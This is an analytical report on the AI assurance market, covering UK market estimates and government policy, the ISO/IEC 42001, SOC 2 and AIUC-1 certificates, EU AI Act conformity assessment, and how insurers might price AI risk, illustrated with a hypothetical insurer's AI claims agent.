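Security and networking companies have bought several independent makers of AI testing software since 2024. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence that year. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera and F5 bought CalypsoAI. The acquired companies made tools for attacking AI systems, for blocking such attacks, or both.

AI developers have also been acquiring evaluation companies or hiring their staff. In 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and much of the staff of Humanloop, a London company whose software helped businesses evaluate their AI products, and Humanloop closed its service. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which makes a widely used open-source tool for testing and red-teaming.

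The two kinds of buyer affect independent supply differently. A security company doesn't make its living from a general-purpose model that it would want to protect, and it can offer the tool to far more customers than a start-up could. However, it has a reason to develop the features that security departments pay for. These would help the insurer find out whether a forged letter can hijack the claims agent, but not whether the agent reads policies correctly.

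A developer that buys a testing company has a more direct conflict of interest. If OpenAI's staff use Promptfoo's tool on an OpenAI model, that is first-party testing, regardless of the tool's quality. An outside auditor may still use the tool, and can inspect or adapt it because the code is open. But the auditor would depend on OpenAI to maintain the tool and keep its library of attacks up to date. When a developer wants a company's staff more than its product, as with Humanloop, customers may have to find another supplier.

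These deals have mostly involved software companies, so they reduce the number of independent tools and toolmakers more than the number of auditors. They may still matter to auditors, who need such tools and compete for the same engineers. The deals also suggest that founders may earn more by selling a testing company than by collecting audit fees for decades. If so, a promising company may not stay independent long enough to become an established institution.

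### How buyers choose

DSIT found that UK demand was most developed in risk-sensitive sectors already used to assurance. Specialist firms' main customers include financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Most buyers wanted assurance to protect their reputation, and DSIT suspects that they do not fully appreciate its other potential benefits.

The department also commissioned a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Nearly all knew of risk assessments (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or conformity assessments (61%), and only 35% knew of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An insurer's board is therefore more likely to ask for a compliance audit of the claims agent than for red-teaming. People in financial services preferred the terms "risk management" and "governance",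 so some may be buying assurance under another name. Only 44% of all respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations, which suggests a need for help but doesn't show that they would pay for it.

Those who do buy assurance have trouble judging its providers. "They can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work," Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom. He added that an impressive LinkedIn profile does not show that someone has done this work before. Fathom reports that buyers rely on reputation and personal networks, and that a Fortune 100 company that needs an evaluation calls one of a handful of recognised names. This is a sensible way to avoid bad assessors, but it makes it hard for good, unknown ones to get started.

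Assessors such as Chowdhury work out new criteria with each client. These can suit the product well, and a client with enough money can have the product evaluated by several methods, which she calls "stacking" evaluations. But a specialist can't easily spread the cost of custom work over many customers. The client also helps define the standard its own product must meet, and Brown worries that firms find it harder to stay independent when each invents its own tests.

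Suppose one assessor offers, for £60,000, to have claims handlers settle several hundred disputes and then to test the insurer's agent on them. Another offers an automated scan and a review of the insurer's policies for £10,000. If the insurer's customers cannot tell the resulting reports apart, the insurer has little reason to pay for the more expensive one. Careful assessors then have to lower their prices, do less thorough work or rely on the few buyers who can tell the difference.

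Economists call this information asymmetry. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, Frontier Economics' summary of its work for DSIT, lists it as one of four market barriers. Another is positive externalities, or benefits to people who do not pay. A test that exposes a fault in the underlying model would help other companies that use the model, but the insurer would bear the whole cost. A third barrier is uncertainty about the AI market, and the fourth is coordination failure. For example, assessors may hesitate to invest in a method before buyers ask for it, while buyers wait for a method that everyone accepts.

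The practitioners' account fits this analysis, but it comes from only three people, who all sell assurance and would gain from a larger and more orderly market. Fathom also campaigns for such a market. Their complaints about their own trade are more persuasive than their expectations of growth. Chowdhury says that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present, while Brown expects legal and other risks to "start generating demand pretty soon".

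### How large the UK market is

The most detailed official figures come from the UK. DSIT estimated in November 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services there. They employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy to produce it. DSIT found that the UK market was larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France.

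The count takes in much more than independent assessors:

| Kind of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, for which assurance is one business among several | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters, which assure AI within their own organisation | 33 |

DSIT counted a firm as specialised if it was based in the UK and assurance products or services were part of its core offering. A firm that sold only software or training, and never assessed anyone's system, could therefore count. DSIT left out non-profits, universities and research organisations because they do not provide commercial services. This rule would exclude groups like METR, even though they help test frontier models.

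The specialists accounted for about £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion, and most were small or very small businesses. DSIT says the specialists and the AI developers together employed 96% of the workforce. That leaves about 500 people across the other 215 firms, or between two and three each on average, so many of the 524 firms do very little of this work.

DSIT compares the 84 specialists with the 17 found in a 2023 government study of the AI sector, and concludes that this part of the market had grown significantly. It probably had, but a search specifically for assurance companies will also find more of them than a general survey of AI businesses.

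None of these figures gives the number of third-party assessors. In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT says only that third-party firms make up "a relatively small portion" of the market. The count of 84 specialists is a poor substitute, because some specialists may sell only tools, while some diversified firms, such as accounting firms, may carry out fully independent audits. The roadmap also cites 161 "UK-based assurance firms" from the same analysis without explaining how they relate to the 524. The rest of the 524 may be foreign companies that operate in the UK. Quoting £1.01 billion as the size of an independent assurance industry therefore overstates it, probably by a wide margin.

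### Why the official forecast nearly tripled

DSIT's 2024 study projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion in GVA by 2035. The September 2025 roadmap raised this to more than £18.8 billion. Both projections start from the same £1.01 billion in 2024, and the market was not measured again between them.

The two figures rest on different assumptions about the future. Frontier Economics obtained £6.53 billion by assuming that the market would keep growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years, or about 18.5% a year from 2024, even if many of the barriers remained. The larger figure applies "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", and requires growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. DSIT does not explain in the roadmap how it calculated this figure, so readers cannot check there how much more AI businesses would have to adopt, or how much they would have to spend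 on assuring it. Wider adoption could plausibly increase spending on assurance, because businesses that use no AI have nothing to assure. But companies could also adopt a great deal of AI and check it themselves, or not check it at all.

The two scenarios have become mixed up. In the foreword to the 2024 study, the minister already wrote that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", although the calculation did not depend on new action. In June 2026, BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* gave the £18.8 billion figure but also quoted techUK's Sue Daley on a market that could grow "six-fold" if barriers were addressed, which would bring it to roughly £6.53 billion. In the same week, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) put the potential at nearly £19 billion. The higher projection is better read as an ambition. The lower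 one at least has a stated method, though a young market's early growth rate is a weak guide to its next decade.

Vendors and market-research companies also publish forecasts, but these cannot be used to check either number because they generally estimate revenue, often worldwide, for categories such as AI governance software. Revenue is larger than GVA for the same work, and adding up every supplier's revenue counts some of it twice. In the example above, the £300,000 that the assessor spends on cloud computing and experts is counted once in those suppliers' sales and again in the assessor's fee. The categories also differ, so a forecast for governance software may include a tool that lists a company's AI systems but leave out a team of claims handlers who test one of them.

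In its study, DSIT estimated a gap of £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion between the market's turnover and what customers might spend. This estimate measures spending, so it cannot be added to the £1.01 billion in GVA. The top of the range is nearly five times the bottom, which suggests that little is known about demand.

### The UK roadmap after a change of government

The roadmap was the UK government's plan to help the market grow. Besides convening a consortium to lay the foundations of an assurance profession, DSIT promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. These measures mostly improve the supply of assurance. Frontier Economics had also suggested incentives for companies to use assurance, but the roadmap includes none and doesn't require anyone to buy it.

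The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium started work in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS leads it, with Emma McGuigan as chair. The other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which researches AI and data), the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith. techUK runs a separate advisory group for industry.

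BCS's list for the first year includes the voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework, a process for registering people who follow the code, and requirements on the information that assessors need from their clients. The consortium is also meant to recommend data standards, ways to make UK qualifications work abroad, and a route to a formally recognised profession. techUK expects professional certification to begin with AI auditing, which it considers the most mature part of the market. A code and a register might eventually help the insurer recognise a competent assessor.

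About six weeks after the launch, Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, abolished DSIT, the department behind it, and divided its functions among other departments. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body for advanced models, to the Cabinet Office. Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reported in September that the business department had taken over AI growth and investment, and that ministers admitted a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department. Neither account mentions AI assurance, which could belong with strategy in the Cabinet Office or with growth in the business department.

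GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. The site's editors add such labels to policy papers after a change of government, and the label does not mean the policy has been withdrawn.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, is still minister for AI and now works across the prime minister's office and the business department. In June he called assurance "a massive part of our efforts to put AI to work". But in October he set out the new government's plans in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), without mentioning the roadmap, the consortium or private assessors. He argued that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" that develop advanced AI, and his remedies were testing by the AI Security Institute, a government team for incidents involving AI agents, and research into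 hardware that could help verify developers' claims. The statement was about security risks from powerful systems, so the omission of assurance for ordinary products is only weak evidence of a change of mind.

Work has continued outside government. In June, techUK said it was preparing a paper on essential services such as energy, water and transport. The paper, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), came out on 30 November.

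The new government inherited the roadmap and has neither withdrawn it nor clearly adopted it. BCS and its partners can finish the roadmap's voluntary code and skills framework without much help from ministers. But a government department would have to take responsibility for the innovation fund, government backing for a professional register, and any pressure on companies to give assessors the information they need. The consortium's first year ends in June 2027, when the government will have to decide whether to renew it.

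## What the existing certificates attest

The UK has no register of assessors yet, but companies that sell AI products can already obtain several certificates to show buyers. The main ones are ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, and from December 2027 the EU will require its own marking on some AI systems. Procurement teams often ask whether one of these can replace another. Fini, a vendor of customer-service agents, says they apply to different things. An insurer looking for an AI claims agent could find a supplier with several of them and still not learn how often the agent wrongly rejects a claim.

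### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. The organisation must have a policy on AI, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and review its own routines. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. As John (2026) tells insurers in *Your AI Is Creating New Risks. Is Your Auditor Looking for Them?*, the standard defines how to govern AI, not how to build it.

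A company hires a certification body, such as BSI, to audit it, because ISO does not certify anyone. The audit has two stages. First the auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for a full audit. Then they interview staff and examine a sample of records, to see whether the company's routines meet the standard and whether people follow them. At the software company behind the claims agent, they might pick three recent updates and ask for the risk assessment, test results and sign-off for each. The company must correct any major failing before it gets the certificate, and somebody who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant it.

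The certificate lasts three years. A smaller surveillance audit takes place in each of the first two years, typically 9 to 12 and 21 to 24 months after certification according to startiso's *Lesson 5.5*, an online course. A full audit comes before renewal.

National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The American one, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that received its own in May 2025. BSI holds accreditations from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA. At first, certifiers worked under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. According to Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), auditors now need specialised knowledge of areas such as data quality, ethics and transparency. The new rules should make audits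 more competent and consistent, but auditors still examine a management system. Accreditation is generally voluntary, so the insurer should look for the accreditation body's mark on the certificate as well as the certifier's.

An organization certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may say that its AI management system conforms to the standard within the scope printed on the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certifiers must forbid clients from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product has passed an assessment.

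The ban makes sense, because the standard sets no maximum error rate. The company must set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose the software company decides that the claims agent may get 10% of disputes wrong. It tests the agent on 200 disputes, finds 18 errors, records the result and approves the release. The auditors would see that the company followed its procedure. They would not have claims handlers settle the disputes again, and they would have no grounds to object even if most insurers wanted a limit of 5%. The company might also have tested the wrong kind of dispute, which an auditor who knows management systems better than insurance could easily miss.

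### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report gives a licensed, independent accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls, the measures that keep its service secure and working properly. The provider describes its system, and the accountant examines the controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the subjects as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the provider chooses whether to add the others. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months, so providers tend to commission a new one every year.

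Under the current criteria, accountants examine an AI product much like any other online service. For the claims agent, the accountant would typically check who can change the agent's instructions, whether the company approves and records its updates, and how it protects customers' files. These are real risks, and a Type 2 report is good evidence about them. Processing integrity comes closest to covering the quality of the agent's decisions, since it concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. But the accountant tests the provider's controls over accuracy. If the control is a monthly review of 50 decisions, the accountant looks for evidence that the reviews took place and that somebody acted on them, and does not reassess the 50 claims.

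An October 2026 draft would make AI more visible in the criteria by adding "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), training data, disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions. Points of focus help the accountant judge whether a company meets a criterion. Under the existing criteria, companies do not have to satisfy every point, so the additions will probably prompt better questions, but some reports may leave them unanswered. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants may adopt them earlier.

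In November the AICPA also opened a consultation on how providers should describe their systems in these reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The description matters to the insurer because it determines what the accountant examines. If the software company describes its hosting platform but leaves out the agent, the accountant's opinion does not cover the agent.

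A provider can correctly say that it has completed a SOC 2 examination. Many advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", which is wrong because the accountant issues an opinion, not a certificate. That opinion may be partly unfavourable. Providers usually show the full report only to customers and serious prospects, under a confidentiality agreement, so the insurer could read it but its policyholders could not.

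### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closest of the three to what the insurer wants to know, because it certifies AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns it. AIUC is an American start-up that launched in July 2025 to offer insurance, audits and certification for agents together (Fortune, 2025). Rajiv Dattani, one of the company's founders, was previously chief operating officer of METR.

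AIUC published the July 2026 release of the standard with its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release contains 51 requirements in six categories: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Most of them call for a policy, a safeguard or a record. For example, a company must stop one customer's data from reaching another, limit the tools its agent can use, and have a plan for cases where false information the agent makes up costs a customer a lot of money.

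Six requirements call for outsiders to test the agent at least every three months. The testers give it hostile inputs and look for harmful outputs, answers outside its intended scope, invented facts, unauthorised use of tools and any other outputs the company has defined as high-risk. AIUC illustrates the method with an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund. The company has to produce its payment tool settings, its transaction limits and its records of what the agent did, and a tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. For the claims agent, such a test would provide useful evidence of whether a forged letter can trigger a payment above the policy limit.

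The certificate would be weaker evidence that the agent reads policies correctly. No requirement deals specifically with wrong decisions. The company could list wrongly rejected claims among its own high-risk outputs, and outsiders would then have to test for them, so the insurer should ask to see that list. It should also ask about human review. AIUC makes it optional to flag high-risk outputs for a person to check, and human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so a certified agent may reject claims without anyone looking at them.

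#### How an agent gets certified

*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes the certification process. The company chooses which agents to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps between the company's practices and the standard, and help it close them. AIUC then runs the technical tests, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says this review includes production code, configuration and logs. The auditor writes the report, and AIUC issues the certificate.

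Schellman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks. Fin, whose customer-service agent holds the certificate, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that it can take up to ten. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests every three months and a new review of the controls every year. AIUC revises the standard quarterly. A revision in January 2026 added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, and another change that quarter merged four requirements into two. Frequent revision suits a fast-moving technology, but it means two certificates issued a year apart may attest different things.

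Sensiba says an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. An agent made by the accounting firm KPMG passed in August 2026, and KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented facts, risky subjects, unsafe content and hidden instructions. KPMG did not report how many tests the agent failed. Even if it passed all 900, the rule of three implies that its failure rate could still be as high as about one in 300, and that limit would not apply to a different mix of attacks. None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate, so buyers have to ask for the results to know how well an agent did.

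#### Who holds it and what they may claim

KPMG names Fin, Harvey (legal work), Cursor and Lovable (both programming) among the other holders. Another holder, the voice company ElevenLabs, has insurance linked to its certificate and contributes to the standard. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* describes a company with AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

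Since June 2026, certified companies listed in the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit that helped develop AIUC-1, have been able to display an AIUC-1 mark there (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Alpharun makes sales-coaching software for insurers and others, and its entry, the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, describes AIUC-1 as a standard that verifies the security, safety and reliability "of a specific AI system or product". The certificate does cover a specific system or product, but saying that it verifies these qualities overstates the result. A holder can fairly claim that a named agent met AIUC-1's requirements and went through its tests. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

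Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which tools and data are in scope. He advises buyers to find out which version the auditor covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

An agent may also change when a customer installs it. The insurer would connect the claims agent to its own files, write extra instructions and set its own payment limits. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board recommends that financial institutions check their own configured system even if the supplier has a certificate. It lists changes to instructions, tools, permissions and customers among the reasons for a new assessment. By that advice, the insurer could not rely on the software company's AIUC-1 certificate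 alone.

#### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. In the ISO/IEC 42001 system, separate organisations write the standard, certify companies and accredit the certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids a certifier from advising a client on the management system it will certify, whereas AIUC helps companies prepare for its own certificate. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this structure creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares it to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings.

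AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The answer has some force, since a rating agency, by contrast, did not have to pay when a bond it had rated highly defaulted. Two of the founders and a consultant to the company also argue that insurers in general reward safer practice (Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*).

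How strongly insurance motivates AIUC to certify carefully depends on who bears the losses. Mindgard reports that AIUC earns commission on policies from a partner insurer. If so, the partner pays the claims, and AIUC stands to lose future commission and perhaps the partnership. That is a weaker and slower incentive than paying the claims itself, while income from a new certificate arrives at once. Insurance would also make AIUC careful only about losses the policies cover, and a customer who gives up after a wrong rejection may never cause an insured loss.

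AIUC disclosed to the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers could itself produce "correlated false confidence".

#### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a combined product that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The pairing is sensible because the accountant's examination covers the company's controls over a long period and AIUC's tests cover the agent's behaviour. It also brings AIUC-1 to a profession with long-standing rules on independence and quality. But the tests of the agent are still AIUC's own,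 and combining two reports does not by itself add a measurement of wrong decisions.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells these assessments, and she calls the offering a promising step. She also argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it later reviews. AIUC's help with closing gaps, as Schellman describes it, seems to raise this concern, although the outside auditor's review reduces it.

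### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The schemes so far are voluntary, but the EU AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a company may sell or start using a high-risk AI system in the EU. Article 43 lets makers do this assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, although press accounts often say that all high-risk systems need an outside assessor. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, it is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for the purpose.

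| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
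| AI that forms part of a product already subject to outside assessment under EU product law, such as a safety component of a lift | The body that assesses the product under that law | 2 August 2028 |

When a maker assesses its own system, it checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and that its technical documentation shows compliance with the rules on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. It also confirms that it designed and monitors the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. ISMS.online, a vendor of compliance software, says the marking shows that a product meets EU safety standards, but for most of the listed uses the marking is based on the maker's own evidence.

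A notified body has to approve the quality management system, audit it periodically and examine the technical documentation. It can ask for more tests or run its own. Its certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for a product. The body's identification number follows the CE marking, so a buyer can see whether a notified body took part. Under either procedure, a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

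Harmonised standards matter more under the AI Act than in most product law, because the maker of a biometric system, such as face-recognition software, needs a notified body to assess it for as long as standards or common specifications are missing. European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a maker who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission asked for standards under the AI Act in 2023, and the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 a standard on quality management became the first major draft to reach public consultation, and the standards bodies adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The delay increases the demand for outside assessment in this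 one field, biometric systems.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not create the legal presumption, and the European bodies drafted a separate standard for the Act's quality management duty. ISO/IEC 42001 may well still be good preparation for the Act, as ISMS.online says, since both deal with risk classification, transparency and accountability.

The duties for listed uses were originally due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, largely because the standards were late, and the amendment that sets the dates in the table came into force in July 2026. The Act therefore does not require makers of the listed systems to carry out or commission a conformity assessment until December 2027.

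The claims agent would probably not need one even then. The Act's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and an agent that settles disputed home or travel claims does neither. If the software company adapted its product to set life insurance premiums in the EU, the new version would be high-risk, but the company could still assess it itself.

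### The certificates applied to the claims agent

The table below assumes that the software company holds each certificate or report and that its scope includes the version of the claims agent offered to the insurer.

| Scheme | What the insurer would learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has routines for assessing risks, approving updates and handling problems, and an outside auditor found that staff follow them | How often the agent is wrong, and whether the company's own limit on errors is strict enough |
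| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the company's controls, for example over access and updates, worked during the period examined | Whether the agent interprets policies correctly or treats groups of customers equally |
| AIUC-1 | The agent has named safeguards, and testers tried to make it leak data, invent facts and exceed its authority | The rate of wrong decisions on ordinary disputes, unless the company had this tested and shares the result; how the agent behaves with the insurer's files and settings |
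| AICPA and AIUC joint offering | The combined findings of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 | The same facts about ordinary disputes and the insurer's own set-up |
| EU AI Act conformity assessment | Probably nothing, because handling home or travel claims is not a listed high-risk use. For a listed insurance use, the maker's own declaration that the system meets the law | Whether anyone outside the company agrees with that declaration |

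## The view that buyers and insurers will build the market

No law makes a company get certified to ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1, so the companies that do it presumably expect to earn the cost back. Some people in the field think this motive will create an assurance industry. They expect business customers to ask for proof before they buy an AI product, and insurers to charge less for products that test well and refuse to cover some of the others, which would give assessors enough paying clients. AIUC, several insurers and many compliance firms hold some version of this view, and the UK government's roadmap, which requires nobody to buy assurance, also relies on it.

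### The commercial case

AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025) argues that businesses hesitate to adopt AI agents because they don't know which tools to trust or who will be responsible for mistakes. Suppose a home insurer is choosing between two suppliers of AI claims agents. One has a certificate that the insurer's procurement team recognises, and the other has to answer a long questionnaire and attend several meetings. The first supplier may well sign its contract months earlier, so the certificate could pay for itself before it prevents any errors.

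The usual precedent is SOC 2. No general law requires software companies to have a SOC 2 report, but many large customers ask for one. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job-seekers, argues in its profile of AIUC that sales of business software sped up once suppliers could show these reports. This is plausible, but the profile is promotional and doesn't measure sales times. SOC 2 does show that buyers can create a large market for an outside examination without a law. It gives less reason to expect that they will ask for checks of product quality, since it covers a company's controls and not the quality of its product.

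The newsletter also cites PCI DSS, the rules for handling payment-card data. Those spread differently, because the card companies made them a condition of taking cards. Supporters of the commercial view hope that insurers will play a similar role for AI. (The home insurer is only a customer here. The insurers in this argument are other companies, which sell cover against losses caused by AI.)

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give the fullest account of how buyers and insurers might build the market. AIUC staff led the work, with co-authors from insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers. They argue that assessors have little money at stake in the risks they assess, whereas an insurer that covers a bad product must pay for the damage. Insurers therefore have a reason to find out which precautions work, demand them, and hire assessors who can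 check them.

Insurers have helped create safety standards before. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories because electrical equipment was causing fires. In practice, insurers came to use its mark to decide whether equipment was insurable, and building codes later required certified products in some cases. In anaesthesia, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims data to find out what was harming patients. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices got 15–25% off their premiums, and deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that many experts consider the project a major cause of the improvement, though better equipment presumably helped too.

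The boldest version of the argument appears in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a certification scheme for high-risk AI and contends that an uncertified system would be uninsurable "and therefore commercially unusable". That would require insurers to refuse to cover uncertified systems and customers to refuse uninsured ones.

### What a reliable certificate is worth

The economic argument doesn't depend on insurance. Suppose half the claims agents on sale are safe and half are unsafe. A safe one is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make. An unsafe one is worth 40 and costs less than that to make. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay the average value:

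0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

This is less than the 80 it costs to make a safe agent, so makers of safe agents withdraw them. Buyers realise that only unsafe agents are left and now pay 40. Safe agents go unsold, even though each sale would have created 20 of value.

Now suppose a perfectly reliable certificate costs 10. A certified agent costs its maker 80 + 10 = 90 and sells for 100, so the sale is profitable again.

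Real certifiers make mistakes. Let f be the share of unsafe agents that pass, and suppose that every seller applies, all safe agents pass, and buyers pay the expected value of a certified agent. For each safe agent with a certificate there are then f unsafe ones, so the price is:

(100 + 40f) / (1 + f)

The maker of a safe agent needs a price of at least 90. If f is the share of unsafe agents that pass, the price of a certified agent equals 90 when 100 + 40f = 90 + 90f, so f = 0.2. If more than 20% of unsafe agents pass, the price falls below 90 and safe agents disappear from the market again.

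| Unsafe agents that pass | Price of a certified agent | Profit on a safe agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 94.5 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 90 | 0 |
| 30% | 86.2 | −3.8 |
| 50% | 80 | −10 |

A strict certifier's fee can deter makers of unsafe agents from applying. A certificate gains such a maker at most 60, by letting it sell an agent for 100 instead of 40. If the agent has a 10% chance of passing, the expected gain is at most 6, so the maker would not pay 10 to apply. The fee deters makers less if they can retake the test without paying again. An unsafe agent with an 11% chance of passing on each of two attempts has a 21% chance of passing at least once, which is enough to ruin the certificate.

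The numbers are invented, but the example shows why demand for certificates is not enough to sustain good ones. Buyers need to know roughly how many unsafe products are certified, which is hard to observe because a certified but unsafe product looks like a safe one until it fails.

### How insurers would use test results

Suppose the software company wants cover against claims that its agent caused a loss. Trout and colleagues say the underwriter, who decides whether to insure the company and on what terms, should ask whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends decisions or carries them out, and how often staff overrule it. The underwriter should also find out who manages the risk, whether that person understands the system, and what records the company keeps of tests and incidents. Companies often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so Trout and colleagues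 also want independent tests, repeated during the year.

They put the results into a formula, which in simplified form is:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a typical loss, and exposure is how much the company uses the agent. The adjustments cover the agent's design, its industry and the risk that one fault will affect many customers at once. Red-teaming helps the underwriter estimate how bad a loss could be, and tests under normal conditions help estimate how often losses will happen.

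Suppose one dispute in 1,000 leads to an insured loss of £3,000, and the agent handles 50,000 disputes a year. The expected loss is 50 × £3,000, or £150,000. With no adjustments and a profit margin of 25%, the premium is £200,000. If tests showed that losses occur in only one dispute in 2,000, the premium would fall to £100,000.

This would be a strong incentive, but gathering the evidence for it would take some 2,000 hours of a claims handler's time. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one in 2,000 would require about 6,000 test disputes without such an error.

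Insurers might give a discount for a certificate or a set of precautions. Trout and colleagues report that cyber-insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and that premiums for nuclear plants have varied by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. A 25% discount on a £200,000 premium is £50,000, which would not cover the £60,000 assessment with claims handlers described earlier but would easily cover the £10,000 scan and policy review. If the underwriter gave the same discount for both, the software company would have an obvious reason to buy the cheaper one.

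Insurers can also refuse cover, exclude particular losses, or pay only if the customer keeps a certificate valid. In cyber-insurance, a lapsed or misrepresented ISO 27001 certificate (for information security) can already cause a dispute over a claim. Insurers would learn from claims which tests had predicted losses and could drop the useless ones, while a buyer who purchases one claims agent every few years has no comparable way to learn.

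### Exclusions and new policies in 2025 and 2026

Most companies have had little reason to buy special AI cover, because their ordinary policies neither mention nor exclude AI. The industry calls this silent cover, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Exclusions could therefore create demand for AI cover by removing protection that companies now get without proving anything about their AI.

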